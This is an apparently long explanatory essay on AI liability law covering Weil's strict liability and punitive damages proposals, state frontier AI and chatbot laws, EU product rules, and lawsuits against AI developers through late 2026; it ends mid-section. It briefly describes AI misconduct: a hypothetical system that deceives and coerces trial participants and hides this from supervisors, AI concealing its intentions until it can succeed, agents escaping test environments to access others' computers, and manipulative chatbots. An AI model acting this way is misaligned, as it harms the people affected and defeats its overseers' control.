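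In the third case, the developer can also blame the criminal. Most courts now ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, but some have protected gun manufacturers even when it was, because they feared the social consequences of liability. States could easily reach different answers about AI. Victims may also have trouble proving where the harm came from. For example, someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

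A defendant may be unable to pay for the largest disasters. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview by Filan, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said he understood that liability policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per death, that covers 1,000 deaths. A company's own assets would cover more, but once they run out, the company pays nothing for additional deaths.

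Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. The expected number of deaths, with eight billion people alive, is 8,000, so the expected harm is

8,000 × $10 million = $80 billion.

The gamble is bad for the world even if future generations count for nothing, but the company would take it.

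### Weil's proposal: strict liability

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers bear that cost before the catastrophe happens. Weil thinks a tax, the usual answer in climate policy, would work badly for AI because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, while two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

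The first change Weil proposes is to make developers strictly liable. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law already treats both of those activities as abnormally dangerous, and a tiger's owner must pay for a neighbor's lost hand no matter how good the fence was.

Judges decide which activities belong in this category by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Only a few companies train frontier models, and nobody knows how to make very capable ones reliably safe, so Weil has a decent argument on most of these points, though AI's usefulness counts against him. In Potter, the trial judge put Firestone's dumping of toxic waste in the category, but the appeals court did not rule on that.

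Van der Merwe and colleagues are less hopeful, because courts rarely add to the list and usually do not apply the rule to manufacturers after they have sold a dangerous object. The second limit matters more for a company that lets anyone download its model, much as a manufacturer sells dynamite, than for one that keeps control of its model by running it on its own servers.

Strict liability would also let victims challenge decisions that negligence law mostly ignores. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil similarly expects that a plaintiff could not win a negligence case by arguing that a company should not have released a model at all. Under strict liability, the company would pay whether or not it was negligent, so it would have to consider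 whether to wait six months for better safety tools.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Strict liability does not help if the defendant cannot pay. Weil therefore also proposes using punitive damages after smaller accidents to charge the company for the larger disaster it risked.

An example with invented figures shows how this works. Releasing a certain model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is

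$1 trillion / 1,000 = $1 billion.

The company also expects the model to cause ten smaller accidents, each doing $10 million of harm. If the courts add $100 million in punitive damages to each, the company can expect to pay the full $1 billion even though nobody could collect for the catastrophe itself. In general, for a probability p, a loss L and n expected smaller accidents, the addition to each is

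p × L / n.

The logic extends Polinsky and Shavell's argument about victims who never sue to include those who are unable to. But $100 million is ten times the actual harm, already slightly more than courts usually allow after State Farm.

Weil's own example, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), needs a much higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. When the system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury decides that using a system this deceptive carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would collect $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation, a ratio of 200 to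 1.

That example assigns the whole $2 billion to one lawsuit, which is right only if the company could expect about one such accident. Weil would also adjust the amount for how closely the small accident is related to the large risk. A system that deceives its supervisors might do so again with higher stakes, so preventing the first deception would probably make a catastrophe less likely. A company whose system misreads a doctor's handwriting should not pay the same surcharge.

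The surcharge would change which cases lawyers take. Under a one-third contingency fee, it would raise a lawyer's fee for one victim's claim in Weil's example from about $33,000 to $6.7 million. Commercial law firms would then have a reason to investigate the near misses that interest safety advocates. Weil has suggested diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would reduce this incentive unless the lawyers were paid first.

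### Why courts would probably refuse

Weil calls strict liability a fairly modest request and the punitive damages "a much heavier lift". Courts normally require malice or recklessness, and the developer in his example might have shown neither. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that this requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, but courts kept it.

The Constitution limits which harms punitive damages may punish, as well as their ratio to compensatory damages. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost its victim far more if it had worked. That precedent helps Weil because it lets courts count harm that did not happen. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court explained that it had meant only potential harm to the plaintiff.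 It held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit.

That restriction would remove nearly all of the surcharge. Even if the catastrophe were certain to kill every participant in the clinical trial, each could count only a 0.2% chance of their own death:

0.002 × $10 million = $20,000,

a thousandth of what Weil wants to award. He thinks that legislation could solve some of these problems, because a statute can drop the malice requirement and give companies fair warning of what they may have to pay. Such a statute would also let companies adjust before the first accident, while judges can announce a new rule only when somebody brings them a case. But a legislature cannot overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution. It might do better to call the charge a civil penalty, as Congress did for water pollution, and let the victims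 sue to collect it.

Weil's proposal has not gone away. He was due to present it again at Harvard in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

### Whether negligence law is enough

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards, because cases move slowly and some harms, such as election interference, do not produce an injured plaintiff. They also worry that strict liability could discourage AI development that benefits people other than the developer. Under a negligence rule, a careful company at least knows that it will not have to pay.

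Weil answers that governments can subsidize useful research directly instead of giving companies a hidden subsidy by letting them endanger people. He also argues that negligence law only makes developers adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability gives them a reason to invent better ones. Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand found two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them. But anyone could buy a radio, and it would be much harder to blame a company for not using a safety method that nobody had invented yet, even though the safety of very capable AI may depend on such a method.

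The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest, since both want legislatures to clarify the rules and liability to continue alongside regulation. They disagree mainly about who knows more. Weil doubts that a regulator can write rules for technology that its own makers do not understand. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that liability depends on the developer's own judgment of the risk, so the companies that release the most models may be the ones that underestimate it most.

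### Judges, juries and probabilities

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the White House, objects to courts making these rules. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he notes that judges, juries and legal scholars built most of strict liability without a vote by any legislature. He also complains of "casino dynamics", in which a few lucky people win large sums. He would rather see businesses divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, or see companies that follow agreed best practices protected from liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they did not intend, and that fifty states could adopt different rules.

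A reader of Ball's essay objected that a bystander injured by an AI system has not signed a contract. Ball says that his scheme probably would not cover catastrophes. His criticism of juries is stronger, because Weil would ask them to make a much harder estimate than the value of a broken leg.

Weil told Filan that each side would call experts and that juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors do not lean in one direction. Companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. This reasoning holds for small errors over many cases, but errors about a rare catastrophe can be enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, as in the example above, while a one-in-a-billion chance is an expected loss of $80 million. Hardly anybody can tell those probabilities apart, and a jury would have to choose between them after hearing from one expert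 who is alarmed and another who is not.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a formula that would increase damages with the number of listed warning signs an accident showed, leaving juries less discretion. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it weights every sign equally and many of the signs are matters of degree.

Weil also replies that every policy on AI risk assumes some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least sees how the system failed before making its estimate. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require a cheap precaution that would be worthwhile under any plausible estimate, while a jury awarding punitive damages under Weil's plan has to settle on a specific number.

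### Small accidents, rare accidents and hidden ones

Companies could respond to the threat of such suits by preventing the accidents that lead to them and neglecting the catastrophe. Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies "to eliminate warning shots, without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk", so he wants the surcharge to depend on how closely the accident and the catastrophe are related. But the jury would then have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

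The plan also fails if there are no small accidents to sue over. In the invented example, suppose that the model has only one chance in ten of causing a smaller accident before the catastrophe. The surcharge would have to be

$1 billion / 0.1 = $10 billion

on $10 million of actual harm, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and about as much as Weil thought any insurer would cover. An AI system capable enough to hide its intentions until it could succeed might cause no earlier accident at all. Weil thinks failed attempts are likely, because some systems will have short-term goals or will act too soon. He acknowledges that other policies would be necessary if he is wrong.

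A more ordinary problem is that companies might conceal accidents. If every accident that looks like a near miss costs an extra $100 million, a company has another reason not to investigate its accidents. By contrast, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty, because the aviation regulator wants to learn about near misses. A law based on Weil's plan would need to require companies to report accidents, and the penalty for hiding one would have to be larger than the surcharge.

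Tort law would still miss some dangers even if everything else worked. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model. A Chinese competitor learns from it, an American rival hurries to stay ahead, and the rival's next model causes a disaster. No court would hold the first company liable. American tort law also could do little about a developer abroad unless countries agreed to enforce each other's judgments.

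### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure themselves for amounts that increase with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A regulator would set the amount of insurance each model needed instead of deciding whether to license it. The company could then release the model if it could afford a policy from a willing insurer or had enough capital to cover the risk itself. Weil intends this requirement to address developers who do not believe in the danger, since an insurer has no stake in the model's success and would lose money by being too optimistic.

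Van der Merwe and colleagues like the idea but think insurers may be worse at supervising their customers than people assume, and may be unable to price a risk that is unprecedented and very uncertain. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes like the records fire insurers have of millions of fires.

The limit on coverage is a problem as well. With a $10 billion policy and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, the insurer's expected payout for it is

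$10 billion / 1,000 = $10 million.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $1 billion, but the premium would reflect only about 1% of that expected harm. Weil would start with a low estimate of what is insurable and let companies prove that they can buy more. If a company could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount, and the punitive surcharge would cover only the risk of larger ones.

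Ball suggests that a collective scheme like the one for nuclear power might eventually cover the rest. Weil objects to copying the nuclear industry's cap on liability. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can require it, so the public can reasonably bear the remaining risk. For AI, he wants developers to bear as much of the risk as possible, because nobody else is in a better position to reduce it.

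A $10 million premium would not discourage a company that expects to earn billions from a model, but insurers' refusal to cover the model would discourage it if the law required insurance. Insurers' most useful power might therefore be to demand outside tests and better security before selling a policy at any price.

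## 2023–2026: AI liability rules, and lawsuits that burden safety advocates

Weil hoped legislators would remove some of the obstacles to suing over catastrophic risk. Three states have since passed laws about such risks, but none of the laws gives victims or advocacy groups a new right to sue a developer over its safety practices. California has, however, given that right to people harmed by companion chatbots.

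| Law | Main duties begin | Who can sue over a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | January 2026 | Attorney general; safety staff, over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 (frontier models) | January 2027 | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | January 2026 | Anyone a violation injures |
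| California SB 1119 (chatbots and children) | July 2027 | Public prosecutors; a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent |

### Why advocates cannot enforce the frontier laws

The three frontier laws are very similar. They apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies must also report serious incidents to the state.

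Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois chose the same lower amounts. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

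New York and Illinois expressly deny private parties a right to sue over violations, while California's law has no such clause, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Advocates therefore cannot use developers' reports to sue them, as environmental groups do with factories' discharge reports. A group that found a mismatch between a developer's framework and its published safety report on a new model could only complain to the attorney general. Advocates also have less evidence than environmental groups, because developers may black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, and the incident reports they send to California are exempt from public records requests. Illinois will make more evidence public from January 2028, when developers must hire independent auditors each year and publish at least a redacted copy of the audit report, including any material departures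 from the law.

There are decent reasons to bar private lawsuits. SB 53 also requires developers to list the languages a model supports, and if anyone could sue, some law firm would eventually do so over a missing language. Greve made a similar complaint about environmental groups. But an attorney general may be busy or friendly with the industry, and legislators could have let private groups sue only when developers made false statements or failed to follow their own frameworks.

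Employees have stronger rights under SB 53, which lets staff who work on critical safety risks sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and discovery might produce documents that an outside group could not demand.

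### The chatbot laws

SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for preventing their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis line. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Under the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

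Suppose that a company never sends the reminders, and that a teenager chats for six hours without a break on each of 100 days. If a court counted every missed reminder as a violation, the minimum damages would be

2 × 100 × $1,000 = $200,000.

The teenager would still have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury. But the fee provision lets a lawyer take a case that mainly seeks an injunction, the kind contingency-fee lawyers usually turn down.

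SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much stricter ones. It passed with only four votes against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. OpenAI supported the law while defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

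The bill's history may help explain that support. Earlier versions imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and allowed punitive damages. Legislators removed both, according to bill summaries published by CalMatters (2026). Families can instead sue over specific failures. *A Victory for Children* (California State Senate), a statement from the legislators who wrote the bill, lists failures involving crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs, but not the risk assessments or audits that the law also requires.

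The harmful outputs include excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children from their families. In the ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that such behavior is a design defect. Under SB 1119, a new law that does not help adults, a child's family has to show that the company did not take reasonable measures to prevent the behavior.

Another California law stops defendants from denying responsibility on the grounds that an AI system acted autonomously, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable.

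### When a developer breaks its own framework

A published framework could still matter in an ordinary negligence suit, because SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", as does the Illinois law. The framework could matter, for example, if a California company promised in it to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, skipped the test before one release, and a terrorist then used that model to kill 60 people.

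California presumes that a defendant who broke a law was negligent if the violation caused the injury and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The relatives of the 60 people who died would have a good argument, since the company broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework and the deaths are the kind of harm SB 53 addresses. They would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would have acted on it.

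A family suing over one suicide could hardly use the presumption, because SB 53 is about incidents that hurt more than 50 people. The family could still show the jury the company's broken promise as ordinary evidence of negligence. A company's own policy makes it harder for the company to claim that nobody thought of the precaution, though it does not set the legal standard of care.

The risk is that developers will promise less to avoid future lawsuits. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a lawyer might advise replacing "we will test" with "we may test". Regulators could prevent this by setting minimum tests, but SB 53 leaves the choice of tests mostly to the companies.

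A suit before any disaster would need another legal basis. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices, so plaintiffs can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), the state's highest court let customers use it to sue over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the banking law itself. SB 53 gives the attorney general sole power to seek penalties but does not mention injunctions. However, since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. A subscriber who paid for a chatbot because of a false safety promise might qualify, but someone who only fears the next model would not. Defendants will also argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 entirely to the state.

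### Congress, the White House and the 2026 elections

Congress could settle many of these questions nationwide by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so families would no longer have to argue about whether ChatGPT is one. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Companies could not use contracts to escape that liability, and states could keep stronger protections. Because the bill is about compensation for harm, it would do little for a plaintiff who wants to prevent a first disaster.

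Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would generally shield an AI developer from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses its tool and a client is harmed, provided the developer has published specified information about the model. It would not protect developers from liability for recklessness or fraud. This would work reasonably well when the professional can check the tool's answer, but badly when the tool is useful because it detects something the professional cannot. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first.

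The Senate overwhelmingly rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (2025). President Trump then tried to limit those laws without Congress by signing an order in December 2025, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration planned to sue states and reduce their broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. By July 2026 the government had not challenged the California or New York frontier AI laws, though Wilson Sonsini thought the audits in the Illinois law might make it a more likely target.

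In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) quotes the company admitting that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

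That wording could decide whether injured people keep their claims. The medical device statute in Riegel v. Medtronic displaced state "requirements", and the Supreme Court held that this included the duties tort law imposes. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), a woman fell overboard and was killed by the boat's unguarded propeller. The boat safety statute displaced any state "law or regulation", but the Court unanimously let her husband sue, partly because another clause preserved such claims. Advocates who read only the safety provisions of a federal AI bill could miss a phrase that ends thousands of lawsuits. Congress could also grant express immunity, as it did for gun makers and vaccine manufacturers.

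Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Congress is now less likely to preempt state AI rules without replacing them, since many of those rules come from states that Democrats govern. Hashim judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A deal might therefore combine federal safety rules with some preemption. Committees can act without the president's signature, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Advocates could get internal documents that way without suing, as the public got some of the tobacco papers in 1998.

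### The European Union's new product rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both this proposal and the EU's revised product liability rules as responses to the difficulty of proving harm from AI.

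Those revised rules are in the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability and covers products that reach the market after that date, expressly including software and AI systems. The main exception is free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity.

European courts usually give plaintiffs much less discovery than American ones, so the rules on evidence may matter most. Suppose a teenager in Germany develops severe depression after months of talking to a chatbot released in 2027. If her family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for relevant evidence from the family.

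The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the company refuses to comply with the order, if the chatbot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the depression, excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court presumes it once the family shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

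The presumption about safety rules will be less useful at first because companies cannot break duties that do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The directive lets victims claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination, invasions of privacy, or damage to property used only for business. An AI worm that shut down thousands of companies could do billions of euros of damage that nobody could recover under the directive. The directive also gives no remedy for the risk of a future catastrophe. The withdrawn proposal would have helped people prove fault when they sued under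 national law over some of the excluded harms, such as discrimination in hiring. People can still bring those claims, but without that help.

European consumer groups have one advantage over American advocates because a separate 2020 directive lets groups approved by a member state sue on behalf of many consumers at once, which can give the groups a repeat player's experience.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

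Discovery can also work against advocates. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In 2025 OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it or its plan to restructure, by NBC News' count. A subpoena orders someone outside the case to hand over documents or testify, and a party's lawyers can issue one without first asking a judge.

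Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. He said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. It demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53 and information about any connection to Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group because of its subpoena. If a group has no insurance, a lawsuit over any report accusing a rich company could put it out of business.

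OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. It had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, and Musk had given $10 million to another recipient, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project both said they had taken no money from Musk, and messages about a state safety bill were unlikely to show who had paid for a brief. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

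The recipient of a federal subpoena for documents can object in writing, and the sender then has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Calvin said that Encode had objected and that OpenAI had not pursued the matter. He added that a magistrate judge had criticized OpenAI's conduct in discovery more generally. Judges can also protect a group's internal discussions under the First Amendment. In Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), the Ninth Circuit did so for the campaign behind California's ban on same-sex marriage, because people speak less freely if their opponents will read their strategy. To use these protections, a group has to know about them and usually has to pay a lawyer, though Encode already had one on staff.

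Musk's suit also revealed a good deal about OpenAI. Its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed in sworn testimony a memo he had written accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Its president, Greg Brockman, had written in a 2017 diary entry that converting the company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Safety groups could read this without paying for the litigation, but they had no say in what Musk's lawyers asked for.

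The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and ruled for OpenAI without having to decide whether the company had betrayed its mission.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

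The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly, the antitrust case that raised the standard for federal complaints, the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough without facts suggesting that they agreed. Companies can also legally lobby the government together, even for rules that reduce competition, under a doctrine from a 1961 case about railroads. Asking the government for a waiver or a mandatory pause is therefore fairly safe.

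A private agreement to pause is much riskier. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the danger of competition was not a defense. Competitors can cooperate on safety standards without unreasonably restraining trade, but a promise by rival companies not to release better models closely resembles the engineers' ban. Private plaintiffs who win under federal antitrust law collect three times their losses.

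Many safety advocates want the leading companies to slow down together. They are not defendants in the suit, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to tell its executives to stop discussing a joint slowdown. The US Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help cautious companies, but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

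### What anti-SLAPP laws cover

Most states have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs), which are suits that target people for speaking out on public issues. California's is one of the strongest. If an AI company sues a small nonprofit for defamation over a critical report, the nonprofit can file a special motion showing that the claim arises from its speech on a public issue. The company must then show with evidence that it has a real chance of winning. Discovery generally stops in the meantime. If the company cannot show this, the judge dismisses the claim and the company pays the nonprofit's legal fees.

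State anti-SLAPP laws would not have helped against OpenAI's subpoenas, because an anti-SLAPP motion challenges a legal claim and OpenAI had made none against the groups. These laws also do not cover federal claims, including antitrust claims. Several federal appeals courts refuse to apply them at all. The Ninth Circuit applies parts of California's law to state claims, but it decided in 2025 that a defendant who loses the motion cannot appeal right away, so a group might have to pay for the rest of the case before appealing. Congress has not passed a federal version.

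AI companies can use anti-SLAPP laws too. If advocates sued a developer over its statements about safety, the developer could argue that the suit targeted its speech on a public issue. California exempts some suits brought solely in the public interest and many claims about a company's statements on its own products. But advocates whose claims fell outside these exceptions could have to pay the developer's legal fees.

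## November 2026: the lawsuit to halt frontier AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceX Super Intelligence, from building AI systems more capable than their existing ones. Earlier plaintiffs who tried to stop engineered bacteria and a particle collider needed a federal decision to challenge. The four groups did not need one because they sued the developers themselves under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but they have to show that building frontier AI breaks some existing law.

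### The plaintiffs and their lawyers

Public Citizen, the best known of the four, is a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI warns about the risks of advanced AI. The first-named plaintiff, Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it moved resources from other work to deal with those risks, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

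Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin filed the case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also lists Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow, a small private firm, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit.

Early news reports did not say who is paying for the suit. A contingency fee would be worthless, because private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the UCL. But California lets a judge order the losing side to pay the lawyers of a plaintiff who secured an important benefit for the public. In Graham v. DaimlerChrysler (2004), the state's highest court held that this can apply even when the defendant gives in before judgment. Federal courts had ruled that out under most statutes three years earlier. The lawyers could therefore ask for fees if the suit pushed a company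 into accepting real limits on its research, even without a judgment. Until then, someone has to finance a case against five companies whose legal departments are among the best funded in the world.

### The order they want

According to EconoTimes, the plaintiffs want to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their most capable one on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at building more capable ones.

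The first prohibition would be hard to enforce because "more capable" has no legal meaning. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at hacking than the last one, or have the same abilities and be harder to misuse. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, so judges are supposed to say exactly what they forbid.

It is also unclear whether the baseline would include unreleased models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a separate suit, alleges that the models OpenAI is now developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. OpenAI could still sell these models if the baseline included them, but otherwise it would have to abandon work it had already done.

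The second prohibition is clearer, but AI already helps with much of the companies' research, so a judge would have to decide when helping becomes directing. Neither prohibition would bind a developer outside the case, such as a Chinese company.

### Which law the companies allegedly broke

Under the UCL, a business practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

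- recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve themselves or their successors;
- trying to build AI that equals or far surpasses people at most mental tasks;
- deploying AI that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- deploying AI that its developer could lose control of.

No statute forbids the first two, and the frontier AI laws deal with catastrophic risk mainly by requiring companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. The plaintiffs therefore rely on a much broader law, arguing that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. California's definition of a nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups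 accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which closely follows California's definition.

Judges first used public nuisance law against things like blocked roads and foul smells, but California's courts have extended it much further. In People v. ConAgra (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, knowing that it was dangerous. That helps the plaintiffs, who also accuse companies of selling something they knew to be hazardous. But the lead was already in people's houses, and although California courts can stop a nuisance before it does damage, they generally want to see that the harm is likely, not just feared. Other states apply the law more narrowly. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to treat the marketing of opioids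 as a public nuisance.

A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if they suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. The plaintiffs may be able to avoid that requirement by suing under the UCL for a violation of nuisance law. The companies will probably argue that this evades a limit the legislature set deliberately.

The plaintiffs have a stronger case against the practices that involve hacking and loss of control. During 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside their test environments and accessed other organizations' computer systems without permission. Unauthorized access is a crime, but usually only if a person acted knowingly, and the companies can say that nobody told the agents to do it. Nuisance law is more useful to the plaintiffs because carelessness can be enough for liability.

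The complaint also relies on the UCL's separate ban on unfair practices, according to the commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. California's courts have never settled on one definition of "unfair". Under a common definition, the judge weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A San Francisco judge could then have to weigh possible human extinction against possible cures for cancer. The judge would do this without a jury, because there is no right to one when private plaintiffs seek only an injunction under the UCL.

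### Staff time as lost money

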